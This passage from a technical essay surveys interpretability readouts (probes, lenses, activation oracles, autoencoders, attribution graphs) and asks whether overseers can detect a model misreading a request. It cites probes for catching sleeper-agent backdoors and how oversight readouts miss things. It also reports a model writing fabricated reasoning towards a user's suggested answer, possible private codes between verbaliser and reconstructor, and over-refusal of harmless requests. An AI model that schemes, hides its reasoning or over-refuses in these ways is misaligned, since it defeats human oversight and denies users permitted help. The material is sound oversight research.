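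Both methods therefore need a named concept and labeled examples of it before anyone can use them to read a model's state. The examples sometimes take little work to write. Anthropic built probes to catch sleeper agents, models that researchers had trained to misbehave when a trigger appeared. The examples were pairs of short dialogues in which a person asks whether the model is doing something dangerous, and the model answers yes in one and no in the other. Probes trained on these generic pairs worked across several models, triggers and kinds of bad behaviour, apparently because the training had made the coming misbehaviour stand out in the activations. The researchers left open whether the same would hold for deception that nobody had trained in on purpose. An office assistant that mistakes the live customer database for a practice copy would be even harder to catch. It may represent deleting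 the database as safe, and then even an accurate probe for danger would not flag the deletion.

### Misreadings nobody thought to look for

The model might misread the secretary in a third way, by taking "table the budget" to mean laying out the figures in rows and columns.

In the two-activation example with v = (2, −1), if this spreadsheet reading adds (1, 2) to the discussion average, the result is (2, 4). The score is then (4 − 4)/5 = 0, the same as for the correct reading, because (1, 2) is at right angles to v and adding any amount of it leaves the score unchanged. The overseer would therefore see no sign in the score that the model is formatting a spreadsheet.

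Better examples would have helped only if someone had thought to include spreadsheets. A probe measures one direction, so in a layer with 3,584 activations, the other 3,583 independent directions don't affect its output. A hundred probes still leave at least 3,484 unmeasured. Most of those directions don't matter to an overseer on a given day, but the probes don't show which ones do. The postponement probe also has no output for "neither", because its formula turns every activation into some probability of postponement.

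This limits probes much more for misreadings than for problems such as harmful requests, where a company can list most of the kinds it wants to catch. No list could cover every way a model might misunderstand a lease. An overseer with good probes for the wrong jurisdiction, the wrong tenant and a missing page would still get no warning if the model applied the amendment to a different flat.

### Using words as ready-made concepts

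The template lens, or T-lens, which Anthropic used in its study of the 2026 cybersecurity incidents, gets its labels from ordinary text. It measures how strongly an activation resembles the average activation before a given word in a large body of text. To make a template for "probably", researchers average the activations from the places where "probably" comes next. This is much like the positive half of a difference in means, with the next word as the label. Any word can have a template, so researchers don't have to collect examples for each concept.

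The person sees a score for each word, but a word can have several meanings. The template for "bank" averages over lenders and rivers, so a high score would not show which meaning the model was using. Scores can also be high for reasons unrelated to what the person is looking for. When Claude Mythos 5 wrote that its surroundings were simulated, scores for words of doubt such as "probably" and "perhaps" were elevated at 11.6% of token positions, against 8.2% in comparison text. If there were equal amounts of both kinds of text, about 41% of the elevated scores would come from the comparison text. The difference may support a cautious statement about a long transcript, but it is no use for flagging a single sentence.

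The Jacobian lens, introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, also produces words but gets them from the model's own machinery. For each layer, the researchers worked out how a small change in the activations h would change the final layer's activations, at that token and later ones. They averaged this over a thousand prompts to get a matrix J. The readout is then

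lens(h) = softmax(W_U · norm(J h))

W_U is the matrix the model normally uses to turn its final activations into a score for each possible next token, norm rescales the activations, and softmax turns the scores into shares that add up to 1. The highest-scoring tokens are the ones this activation would, on average across contexts, make the model more likely to say now or later.

This list can contain words that are nowhere in the conversation. While Claude Sonnet 4.5 counted to five, the list included "halfway" and "done". An overseer doesn't have to choose the words in advance, which is an advantage over a probe, and "spreadsheet" might well appear in the secretary's case. But the basic version covers only concepts that fit in a single token, and in roughly the first third of the model's layers the lists are mostly noise. The list also doesn't show how concepts relate. "Lease", "amendment"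 and "notice" could all rank high whether the model gave the amendment precedence over the lease or the reverse.

### Activation oracles

In December 2025, Anthropic presented activation oracles, which are language models that answer questions about activations in ordinary language. Because the answers are sentences, they can express relations. An overseer can ask what the user seems to want, or which document the model is relying on, and can change the question without training anything new.

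Karvonen and colleagues describe the method in *Activation Oracles* (2025). They copy the model they want to read and add a small set of trainable weights to make the oracle. Its prompt contains a written question and some placeholder tokens, and they insert the recorded activations where the placeholders would normally enter the model. For each token, the copy already takes in a list of numbers the same length as an activation, so it can process activations as if they were unusual words.

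An activation oracle has to learn what a model's activations mean. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) describes the standard training as a mix of conversations paired with questions, yes-or-no classification tasks, and practice at predicting the text just before or after the activations. The researchers know the right answers because they know the text. For example, if a hidden instruction told the model to bring up quantum mechanics, they can ask the oracle what the assistant is going to talk about. Karvonen and colleagues used about a million examples. Training took 10 H100 GPU-hours for an 8-billion-parameter model and 90 H200 GPU-hours for a 70-billion-parameter model.

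Because of this training, an oracle can reconstruct the surrounding text from the activations and then answer from that text, a problem that *Building Better Activation Oracles* calls text inversion.

That is a serious flaw when the goal is to notice misreadings. Suppose the model took the secretary to mean postponement. When asked what the secretary wants, the oracle might rebuild the message, interpret it afresh and answer "a discussion". The overseer would then learn what the message meant but would not notice that the model had misread it. Or the oracle, being a copy of the same model, might misread the rebuilt message in the same way. Its answer would then correctly report the model's reading, but only because two similar models make similar mistakes. Tests on text that the model understood properly cannot reveal either problem.

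An oracle's answer can also depend on how the question is worded. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles on a narrow set of questions and found that simple rewordings moved the scores by up to 10% in either direction. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), an oracle had to choose whether "evaluation" or "deployment" described where the model took itself to be. Because an oracle may be biased towards whichever word comes last, the researchers asked the question with the words in both orders and averaged the difference between their scores.

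That works for a two-way choice, but open questions are harder to control. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) cites safety tests in which about half of the free-text answers were too generic to check. An oracle's "no" isn't safe to rely on either, because an activation can contain information that the oracle can't put into words. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) makes this distinction and describes oracles that developed blind spots for particular concepts after further training.

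### How a natural language autoencoder learns to write descriptions

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes whatever the activation contains without being given a question, whereas an oracle needs someone to think of one. Training an NLA also doesn't require anyone to know the right description.

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes three copies of one language model. The target model is frozen and only supplies activations. The verbaliser receives a fixed prompt in which one activation replaces a special token, and writes four or five short snippets about that activation. The reconstructor sees only those snippets, not the activation or the text it came from, and tries to reproduce the activation.

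The loss that training tries to reduce is the average squared distance between the original activation h and the reconstruction:

loss = average of ‖h − AR(z)‖²

where z is the description and AR(z) is what the reconstructor makes of it. The reconstructor learns in the ordinary way, by adjusting its weights to bring its output closer to h. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning: it writes several descriptions of the same activation, each earns a reward of −‖h − AR(z)‖², and training makes the better ones more likely.

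Suppose the activation at the end of the secretary's message is (0.6, 0.8). From "request to postpone a budget item" the reconstructor produces (0.6, 0.7), a squared error of 0.01. From "request to open the budget for discussion" it produces (0.8, 0.6), an error of 0.08, so training favours the description that mentions postponement. If the model has misread the secretary, this description would help an overseer notice, even if nobody had thought of postponement beforehand.

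But the reward depends only on the reconstruction. If the verbaliser wrote an unrelated phrase such as "seventeen purple elephants" and the reconstructor had learned to turn it into (0.6, 0.8), the error would be zero and the reward would be at its maximum. In principle, the two models could develop any private code this way. Even without a code, a description can contain false details while losing little reward, because naming the wrong king of the right dynasty still helps the reconstructor get close to the original vector.

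The verbaliser's text stays readable mostly because of how it is trained before reinforcement learning. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 read many snippets of text, each cut off at a random point, and write down what a language model would probably be "thinking about" there. They trained the verbaliser to produce these notes from the corresponding activations, and the reconstructor to produce the activations from the notes. During reinforcement learning, they also penalised the verbaliser for drifting too far from this starting point. In early runs without the notes, some verbalisers wrote garbled text even as the reconstructions improved, which shows that the reward doesn't require the text to make sense.

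Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the notes from the text without seeing the activations, so where the target model had misread a passage, the notes would tend to teach the verbaliser the correct reading. Only the later reinforcement learning encourages it to report the mistake. That stage raised the fraction of variance explained in reconstruction from 0.3–0.4 after the notes to 0.6–0.8 in the finished NLAs, where 0 means always guessing the average activation and 1 means a perfect copy. The unexplained 20–40% of the variance could still hold a misreading that the description leaves out.

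Text inversion is possible here too, and the descriptions sometimes quote the context word for word. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that the verbaliser can't copy everything, because its descriptions are under 500 tokens and the training passages were longer. The limit does less to prevent copying with a short email, which would fit in the description whole.

Researchers can also use the reconstructor to test whether a description captures something that affects the model's output. They edit the description, reconstruct activations from both versions, and add the difference to the model's own activations. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a rhyme, and the NLA's descriptions suggested that it would choose "rabbit". When the researchers changed the rabbit words to mouse words and added the resulting difference, the model switched to "mouse" or "house" about half the time.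 The descriptions had therefore captured something that influenced the answer, but since the edit worked only about half the time, they may also have missed a lot or got it wrong.

Generating these descriptions takes a lot of compute. The verbaliser writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so a full reading of a 300-token message at one layer takes 150,000 tokens, about the length of a novel. Because sampling is random, a careful reader will also want several descriptions of the same activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues put the practical limit for reading every token at around ten thousand tokens of transcript, which long agent tasks exceed. The reinforcement learning for a 27-billion-parameter model took a day and a half on 16 chips, or 576 chip-hours.

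### The readouts side by side

An SAE or a transcoder also reports concepts that nobody specifically chose to look for, but it can only use the features it has already learned. People also have many features to look through, since even a short transcript can produce thousands to millions of feature activations, according to Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026).

| Readout | Must someone choose the concept beforehand? | What the person sees | Cost | Main way of going wrong |
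| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear probe | Yes, with labeled examples | A percentage | Very low once trained | Learns something that merely accompanied the concept in the examples |
| Difference-in-means score | Yes, with two groups of examples | A number | Very low | The same, plus a misleading zero point |
| Template lens | Only a word | A score for each word | Low once the averages exist | Mixes the different uses of a word |
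| Jacobian lens | No | A ranked list of words | Low once the matrix exists | Misses longer concepts and how concepts relate |
| SAE | No, but the SAE must have learned it | A long list of labeled features | High to train, moderate to run, slow to read | A wrong label, or a missing feature that others stand in for |
| Attribution graph | No, within the features available | A diagram for one prompt | High, with expert work on each prompt | Labels and simplifications that don't match the original model |
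| Activation oracle | No, but someone must ask a question | A written answer | Moderate to train, one short answer per question | Answers from the reconstructed text, or guesses from the question |
| NLA | No | Several snippets of text per activation | High to train, about 500 tokens per activation | Plausible statements that are false |

An NLA doesn't require anyone to choose a concept in advance, but its omissions are harder to interpret than a probe's low scores. A low score from a probe for postponement is at least some evidence against postponement. If an NLA's description doesn't mention postponement, the verbaliser may have used its few snippets for something else, such as the email's formal tone. What an NLA does report without prompting can carry more weight than an oracle's answer to a leading question. For example, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found descriptions that called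 an English-speaking user a native Russian speaker, which no one was likely to ask about.

They suggest using NLAs to come up with explanations and other methods to check them. An overseer with a lot of traffic could divide the work the same way. For a 7-billion-parameter model, writing one NLA description takes roughly a billion times as much arithmetic as computing one probe score. The overseer could read descriptions for a small sample of requests, find that the model sometimes turns budgets into spreadsheets, collect more cases and train a probe to check every request for that mistake. This would work only if the sample included a case of the mistake and the overseer noticed it.

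## Cases in which researchers traced a misreading inside a model

Researchers who trace a misreading usually don't have to search for one first, because they start from an answer they already know is wrong. They look for the internal activity that produced it, change that activity, and see whether the answer changes.

### Decimals, dates and Bible verses

In October 2024, Kevin Meng and colleagues at Transluce released Monitor, an interface that groups active neurons by their automatically written descriptions and lets a user switch whole groups off. In its best-known demonstration, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was asked whether 9.8 or 9.11 is bigger, a question many models of the time got wrong, and it chose 9.11. Monitor showed activity in neurons whose descriptions mentioned dates and Bible verses. This suggests that the model may have read the numbers as dates or verses, since 11 September comes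 after 8 September and verse 9:11 comes after verse 9:8. When the team suppressed such neurons, the model answered correctly.

The Monitor interface provided a possible reason for the mistake, which is that the model had read the numbers as something other than decimals. Anyone who can compare decimals can see the mistake itself without Monitor.

A reader's comment on *Introducing Transluce*, the laboratory's launch letter, describes a similar repair. The reader asked Llama how many rs are in "berry", and it answered zero. Monitor showed active neurons related to currency and Indian cities, presumably because "Rs" is an abbreviation for rupees. After the reader suppressed them, the model answered two. The reader had been trying to debug letter-counting errors with SAEs for a while before this attempt worked.

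Such repairs are easy to overrate because, when a question has only two likely answers, any disturbance that steers the model away from one will often lead it to the other. A successful repair is therefore most informative when suppressing unrelated neurons does not have the same effect.

The decimal error also has simpler explanations. *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026) attributes it to the way models split text into tokens. A model often receives 9.11 as "9", "." and "11", and 9.9 as "9", "." and "9", so if it compares the last tokens, 9.11 looks bigger. Levy and Geva (2024) argue in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* that models represent numbers digit by digit instead of as quantities. They had Llama 3 8B compare whole numbers below 1,000 that differed in one digit. It was wrong on 6% of pairs that differed in the units and 8% of pairs that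 differed in the hundreds. If it represented quantities, it should have found pairs like 200 and 700 much easier to tell apart than pairs like 200 and 207.

Neither explanation requires the model to associate 9.11 with dates or scripture, but both are compatible with that association. Once a model has split 9.11 into a 9 and an 11, the number looks more like a date or a verse.

Some models may answer questions about numbers without using the numbers' values. *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (2026) tested open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on pairs of numbers in different notations, with one worked example in the prompt. The best model was right 70% of the time. Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B almost always named the second number, whatever its value, and further tests suggested that they were superficially imitating the example. Their errors therefore shouldn't be attributed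 to how they interpreted the numbers.

*Even Heads Fix Odd Errors* (Sandoval, 2025) comes closest to rechecking the Monitor case, using the same Llama model and the same two numbers. The model was always wrong with one prompt format and always right with another. Sandoval inserted layer 10's attention output from a correct run into a failing one, which repaired the answer. The reverse swap caused the error.

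Sandoval also compared 20 active SAE features from each kind of run at that layer and found that 16 were the same. Most of the features a readout of the failing run would show are therefore also active when the model answers correctly. The Bible-verse explanation needs the same comparison, because if the verse neurons are just as active in correct runs, their activity alone cannot explain the mistake.

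Sandoval's explanation is no better supported. The main text lists a question-and-answer format as the one that fails, but an appendix lists it as the one that works. The paper reports success on four of five number pairs, but its detailed results show the error on only two pairs and a repair on only one. The thousand trials behind its main result repeat a single prompt with randomness turned off, so they amount to little more than one observation. Two years after Monitor, researchers can reproduce and repair the error, but they still disagree about its cause.

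### A request the model had not put together

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used attribution graphs to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. In one prompt, they hid the name of a weapon in the first letters of unrelated words, then told the model to put the letters together and explain how to make the weapon. The model wrote out the word and began to answer, then stopped and refused. When the researchers asked the same thing openly, it refused immediately.

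Anyone reading the coded exchange would see that something had gone wrong, and would probably conclude that the model had worked out the word, understood the request and answered anyway.

The graph pointed to a different explanation. Separate paths each extracted part of the word and raised the score of the matching output. The model did not combine the parts internally, so it did not represent the weapon until it had written the word. The output scores fit this explanation because they gave the model roughly a 10% chance of misspelling the word.

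The model carried on even after the weapon's name appeared in the text. At that point, two features related to harmful requests were active at only about 30% and 10% of the strength they had when the question was asked openly. Lindsey and colleagues suspected that the model had not yet connected the weapon with the instruction to make something. To test this, they strengthened a feature for making that weapon just after the word appeared. The harmful-request features became active, and the model could refuse immediately. Strengthening features for the weapon in general raised the chance of refusal to 6% at most.

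That contrast is better evidence than a single successful repair, because both changes made the weapon more prominent but only the one that supplied the missing connection had much effect. However, that effect required an artificially strong push, at ten times the level the feature later reached by itself.

A few words later, the model had restated the request in its reply, and features for making the weapon rose to about 80% of their level when the question was asked openly. The misreading had ended by then, but the model usually finished the sentence anyway, apparently because completing a grammatical sentence outweighed refusing. An overseer watching the internals would have found almost no sign of danger at the start, and a clear sign only once the danger was already visible in the text.

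The graph traces only active features, so it cannot show why the refusal features mostly stayed inactive.

### Familiar names and invented facts

The error in another of their cases is much harder for a non-specialist to see. When they asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, it answered "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in Karpathy's field that he did not write.

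To find out what had happened, the researchers began with simpler questions. When they asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model replied that it could find no record of such a person. The graph showed a group of "can't answer" features that seem to be active by default whenever a user asks the assistant something. Features for unfamiliar names strengthened them further. When the question was about the basketball player Michael Jordan, features for known names and known answers suppressed the "can't answer" group, and the model answered. When the researchers strengthened these known-name and known-answer features on the Batkin question, the model invented an answer, naming a seemingly random sport, occasionally chess.

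Several of the same features were active on the Karpathy question, though more weakly than for Jordan. When the researchers suppressed them substantially, the model declined to answer. It also declined, without any intervention, when they asked for a paper by Josh Batson, one of the researchers, whose name it did not recognise. The model probably invented an answer about Karpathy because it recognised his name and responded as if it also knew his papers.

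Strengthening the unfamiliar-name features on the Jordan question unexpectedly failed to make the model refuse, and most of the interventions worked only at strengths far above the features' normal activity. Lindsey and colleagues concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism.

An overseer would gain more from a warning here than in the decimal case, because the error isn't visible in the output. But the known-name features are also active when the model answers correctly. Their weak activation on the Karpathy question might serve as a warning, though a comparison with one basketball player isn't enough to set a threshold.

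The "I don't know" features are ambiguous too. In August 2025, Anthropic traced how the same model processed a prompt that told it to be a preschool student and then asked for the square root of 27. The model replied "I don't know", although it answers correctly without the role. Features for a child speaking had strengthened the path towards that reply. An overseer who saw the path active might mistake the role-play for a gap in the model's knowledge.

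### Refusals of harmless requests

In *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026) describe a user who asks a model to analyse the sentiment of the sentence "How to kill a person?" The task is harmless, but a model may refuse it, which researchers call over-refusal. The obvious explanation is that the model treated the word "kill" as a threat.

Users can notice such an error without a readout, because they know what they meant and can see the refusal. The internals can help show whether the model misread the request at all.

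Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found evidence that models often refuse harmless requests without misreading them as harmful. They recorded activations at the last token of the user's own words and at the end of the formatting that follows. When a model went on to refuse a harmless request, its activations tended to resemble those for other harmless requests at the first point and those for refused requests at the second.

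To separate harmfulness from refusal, the researchers added a question to harmless requests, asking whether the request could cause harm. The model had to answer "Certainly" or "No". Pushing its activations along the direction that distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones changed the answer to "Certainly", while pushing them along the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

The first result is convincing, since merely pushing the model towards refusing would have favoured "No". The second is less convincing because, if the refusal direction promotes words of refusal, it would keep the answer at "No" even if the model's underlying judgement had changed. A reader of the LessWrong version of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* questioned whether answering "No" counts as refusing. The researchers replied that the direction may work at a shallow level, by promoting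 refusal words, and that it remains open whether models represent the broader idea of declining to answer.

Maskey and colleagues studied Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on five tasks, including translation and sentiment analysis. In the middle layers, the activations grouped by task, and those for wrongly refused requests stayed in the group for their task, so the model still represented a request as translation when it refused to translate.

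Removing the general refusal direction cut the model's refusals of harmful requests from 68% to 20%, but it reduced the mistaken refusals by less. Someone trying to fix the mistaken refusals on the assumption that both kinds had the same cause would therefore have done more damage to the useful kind. A correction fitted to each task removed the mistaken refusals entirely and had less effect on refusals of harmful requests. Probes could also distinguish the two kinds of refusal even in the earliest layers, but Maskey and colleagues warn that this may only reflect differences in wording, because the prompts came from different datasets.

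Users can see the refusal in these cases, but they could not in preliminary experiments that Anthropic published in November 2025. Claude 3.5 Haiku answered all 129 two-option questions correctly. When the researchers preceded each question with a statement suggesting that the user would do something harmful with the answer, accuracy fell to 48.1%, about what guessing would achieve. When the model got a question wrong, it chose the other option, so a user who didn't already know the answer couldn't tell that it was wrong.

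A feature that marks correct answers was still more active on the right option in about 93% of the questions. The researchers found that a refusal feature was interfering with the attention heads that normally carry the correct option forward. This interference happened earlier than the last-moment switch away from the right option that they had first considered as an explanation. Suppressing the refusal feature restored accuracy to 93%.

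The statements in this experiment did suggest harm, so the model had not misread them. But if it mistook a novelist's question for a plan to cause harm, the same mechanism might produce a wrong answer, with no refusal to alert anyone to the mistake. Anthropic did not test that, but it did find signs of similar interference when users list medical symptoms and ask for a diagnosis, a request the model normally answers by sending them to a doctor.

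### Sentences that invite a wrong first reading

Hanna and Mueller (2024), in *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models*, used SAEs to study how two small models handle garden path sentences, whose grammar leads readers to misread them at first. For example, most people who read "After the politician signed the bill" assume that the politician signed the bill. If the next word is "was", they have to revise that reading, because "the bill" is the subject of a new clause.

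Hanna and Mueller stopped each sentence before the ambiguity was resolved and compared the probabilities of different next tokens. In this example, a comma fits the reading in which the politician signed the bill, and "was" fits the other. Pythia-70m, a tiny open model, gave the comma a higher probability. They then identified the features that most influenced this difference. Some detected grammatical structure, such as subjects, objects and the ends of clauses. Many others responded to a single word, such as "the", which should not favour either reading.

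On the ambiguous sentences, features for both readings were active at the same time, with more than half of each reading's features active on average. A readout that gave only the strongest interpretation would make the model look more committed to it than it was. It would be more useful for an overseer to know that both readings were active and that the model was leaning towards one.

The model's preference reversed when the researchers strengthened the features for subjects, switched off those for objects, and changed the features for clause endings to match. Changing the same number of randomly chosen features had no effect. The test needed this control because, with only two options, any disturbance might have flipped the preference.

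The list of features was still far from complete. Hanna and Mueller measured how well the chosen features alone reproduced the full model's preference, where 1 would be a perfect match. The features scored 3.48 for sentences like the one about the politician and 0.20 for another type. The 3.48 score means the chosen features produced a far stronger preference than the full model has, so the list must have left out features that weaken that preference.

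The most important result for an overseer came next, when the researchers gave Gemma-2-2b, the larger of the two models, complete sentences followed by yes-or-no questions. They illustrate the task with "The boy fed the chicken smiled", which means that the boy who was given the chicken smiled, so the right answer to "Did the boy feed the chicken?" is no. Gemma answered 83% of the questions correctly for one sentence type and 71% for the other.

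Gemma's wrong answers do not seem to have come from the wrong parse. The features behind its answers had almost no overlap with those behind its earlier reading of the sentences (0% for one type and 0.2% for the other), and changing the earlier features barely affected its accuracy. Many of the influential features were unrelated to grammar and simply promoted "Yes" or "No". Some of those for "Yes" also responded to phrases such as "Of course".

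An overseer who spotted the wrong parse would therefore have learned little about whether the later answer was wrong. The same could be true of other readouts taken partway through a task. Someone also has to show that the misreading still affects the reply, as researchers did with interventions in the Karpathy case.

### How much a handful of cases can show

These cases show that researchers can sometimes locate and correct a misreading, but not how often they can. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They published the successes, which they describe as a biased sample, and they say that even in these cases the graphs explain only a small fraction of what the model was doing.

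The one-quarter figure does not measure the share of errors that tracing can catch, because the researchers judged for themselves what counted as satisfying, and the model had answered many of the prompts correctly. Nobody has published the corresponding figure for a representative set of misread prompts.

Tracing is also slow. Lindsey and colleagues report that a trained person can often spot the key mechanisms in a graph within ten minutes and understand the overall picture in one or two hours, but testing that understanding takes more time. At an hour and a half each, tracing the 10,000 requests in the earlier example would take one person 15,000 hours, or more than seven years of full-time work. For now, tracing is mainly useful for explaining an error that someone has already found.

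It also helps to know what to look for. In one case that Lindsey and colleagues studied, a user asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to work through a calculation it could not do, and suggested an answer. The model wrote out plausible steps that led to the user's number. The graph showed that it had worked backwards from that number to fill in the steps. An overseer would want a readout for this kind of error because the written reasoning hides it. But the researchers had a clear guess about the result before they started, and they acknowledge that an audit without one would be harder.

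Finding no problem in a graph is even less informative. Lindsey and colleagues warn that their method could very easily miss a computation that matters for safety, so an overseer should take only slight reassurance from such a result. A fairer test of any readout would mix correct and wrong answers, withhold the answer key from the person or system interpreting the readout, and count the errors caught and the false alarms.

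## Automatic tests of whether internal features flag errors

Benchmarks come close to such a test without needing people. Researchers run a model on questions with known answers, train a detector on the model's activations for some of the questions, and measure how well the detector separates wrong answers from right ones on the rest. They can do this for thousands of answers, whereas tracing covers a handful.

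Most of these studies report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). This is the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen error above a randomly chosen correct answer, so guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect detector gets 1. A detector can score well above 0.5 and still be a poor alarm. If the scores for right and wrong answers form two bell curves of equal width, the readout in the earlier example, which flagged 80% of misread requests and 5% of the others, has an AUROC of about 0.96. Under the same assumption, a readout with an AUROC of 0.72 and the same 5% rate of false alarms would catch about 20 of the 100 misreadings instead of 80, and the overseer would still have 495 false alarms to check.

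### The keys that predicted failure

*Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (Moghadasi and Ghaderi, May 2026) tested whether GPT-2 small, a 124-million-parameter model from 2019, could keep track of two people in a sentence. A typical prompt was "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right next word is "Mary". The model got 239 of 300 prompts right.

The researchers then looked for SAE features that were more active when the model failed. One of the 24,576 features stood out, with an average activation of 10.28 on failed prompts and 0.18 on successful ones. Its automatically generated label was about cryptographic keys. The feature was active almost only on the 45 prompts in which one person gave the other "the keys". The model failed on 42 of those prompts, but on only 19 of the other 255.

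This looks like the kind of error an overseer would want a readout to reveal. The model seems to have taken house keys for encryption keys and lost track of the people, and the label names the wrong sense of "keys". Moghadasi and Ghaderi say they first interpreted the result this way.

Then they removed the feature from the model's activations on the 45 prompts. If the feature had caused the failures, removing it should have raised accuracy, but accuracy fell from three right answers to two. This result rules out only the simplest version of the explanation, because the cause could still lie in an earlier layer or in several features together.

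The scoring may explain the failures, because it counted any first word other than the right name as wrong. "Gave the keys to" leads naturally to "the car", and if GPT-2 often continued that way, it had not confused the two people or the two kinds of key.

On its own, the feature predicted failure about as well as a text search, with an AUROC of 0.839. Flagging every prompt that contains the word "keys" would catch 42 of the 61 failures with three false alarms, for an AUROC of 0.838. A probe on the model's 768 raw activations reached 0.929, and a probe on the 100 most relevant SAE features reached 0.927.

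The researchers also repeated the audit with new random sets of prompts. The model still failed on 75% to 93% of the "keys" prompts, but the cryptography feature ranked first only in the original set. The leading features had been almost tied, so a different draw of prompts reordered them. An overseer with another sample would have seen a different top label and might have explained the same failures differently. Without the "keys" prompts, the number of features clearly linked to failure dropped from 146 to 5, so most of the apparent evidence about failure in general came from a single word.

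### Features that predict errors but rarely cause them

In a much larger study, Nourbakhsh and colleagues examined the difference between predicting an error and causing one. They used almost 1.5 million prompts made from eight sets of multiple-choice questions. The two Gemma 3 models they tested answered 44% and 59% correctly on average.

Detectors based on SAE features separated wrong answers from right ones with an average AUROC of 0.715. They did slightly better, at 0.739, on errors the model made with high confidence. These errors matter because readers can't see any doubt in the output. They were also common, as both models assigned a probability of at least 70% to more than nine in ten of their wrong answers.

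These scores cover more than misreading. In HaluEval, one of the eight sets, the model must pick the answer that a supplied passage supports, but most of the others test knowledge or reasoning. A detector could do well on those by recognising questions the model knows little about.

A feature could also do well by responding to the format, such as being active whenever the correct option has the letter A or whenever the prompt ends with a particular phrase. Nourbakhsh and colleagues therefore presented the questions in three layouts and four answer orders, and discarded features that depended strongly on such details or on the topic and length of the text. Of 81,304 candidates, 2,205 passed this and several other checks.

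From the best of these, the researchers chose 55 features whose directions pointed towards right or wrong answers, and changed them one at a time. Changing a selected feature over the question or the answer options corrected 0.19% of wrong answers, compared with 0.06% for random active features. Across 41,280 such changes, the selected features corrected 35 wrong answers and spoiled 36 correct ones.

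A feature can still predict errors without causing them, but one that tracks the layout of a test will stop being useful when the layout changes. Anyone who takes its label as the reason for the mistake will also be misled.

Nourbakhsh and colleagues adapted an existing detector, HalluSAE, to their models. It predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.775, but 95.5% of the features it used failed the check for format and topic, and randomly chosen features did nearly as well, at 0.761. The HalluSAE features also moved the model's preferences much more than the selected features did, but did not correct answers any more reliably.

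### Sparse features against ordinary probes

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) compared probes that use SAE features with ordinary probes on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline made the front page or whether one statement follows from another. Most of the experiments used Gemma-2-9B. The SAE probes used the 16 or 128 features that differed most between the "yes" and "no" examples, while the ordinary probes applied five standard methods to the raw activations.

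The experiment imitated a researcher who picks whichever of several tools does best on validation data, before seeing the test results. This is fairer than trying many SAEs and reporting the one that happened to do best on the test data. With plenty of balanced data, the researcher would have picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance would have dropped slightly.

Kantamneni and colleagues expected SAEs to help in harder conditions, because a probe limited to a few meaningful features should have less room to overfit. They cut the training data to as few as two examples, made the "yes" cases as rare as 5%, and mislabeled up to half the examples. SAE probes did not improve average performance in any of these conditions. They also generalized worse to test text that differed from the training text, such as text in another language. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on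 SAE Probing* reports that SAEs repeatedly looked promising until the team found a stronger baseline.

In the most relevant of these tests for an overseer, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) trained probes on Gemma 2 9B to recognise harmful requests even when the wording was misleading. Some harmful requests included jailbreaks, which are instructions meant to get past a model's refusals. Some harmless requests contained alarming text but only asked for something like a word count. The researchers then tested the probes on 3,850 prompts from other sources, with jailbreaks and harmless tasks absent from the training data.

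An ordinary linear probe was almost perfect, even on the new kinds of prompt. No single SAE feature was enough, even on the training data. About 20 features combined did well on familiar prompts but clearly worse on new ones, and further training the SAE on chat conversations closed only about half the gap.

Smith and colleagues also applied a linear probe to the SAE's reconstruction of the activations. This probe could use every dimension of the reconstruction, not just a few features, but it still did significantly worse on the new prompts than a probe on the original activations. The SAE had therefore lost some of the relevant information before anyone chose which features to use.

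SAEs did help the team prepare the data. Using them, the team found that the harmful and harmless examples differed in formatting, such as whether they ended in brackets. It removed those differences, which the ordinary probes might otherwise have learned. The comparison may therefore slightly understate the usefulness of SAEs, although the team thinks it could have found the problem without them, given more time.

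*Do SAE Features Actually Help Detect Jailbreaks?* (Rahman, 2026) compared eight detection methods on six datasets and four models with up to 70 billion parameters. SAE features did worse than raw activations on every model. On Gemma-2-2B, SAE features scored 0.712 and raw activations scored 0.949. At a 5% false alarm rate, and assuming the same bell curves as earlier, those scores correspond to catching about 20% and 75% of jailbreaks. The gap was much smaller on the largest model. On Llama-3.1-8B, SAE features scored 0.477, slightly worse than guessing, which may be due more to that particular SAE than to the method.

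### What reconstruction training leaves out

The way an SAE learns can explain the lost information. Suppose one direction in the activations represents the topic of a conversation and has strength 10 on 5% of tokens. Another, at right angles to it, is present when the model has mistaken a quotation for an instruction, and has strength 1 on 1% of tokens. The average reconstruction error from leaving a feature out is roughly

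frequency × strength²

Learning the topic reduces the reconstruction error by 0.05 × 10² = 5, while learning the misreading reduces it by 0.01 × 1² = 0.01. If the SAE has room for only one of the two, it will learn the topic, which reduces the error 500 times as much. The reconstruction then preserves 99.8% of the total squared strength but contains no trace of the misreading.

The sparsity penalty can remove a weak signal even when the SAE has room to represent it. For a feature of true strength a, the loss (a − z)² + λz is lowest when the SAE's activation z is a − λ/2, or zero if that is negative. With λ = 2, the topic feature falls from 10 to 9, while the misreading feature falls from 1 to 0.

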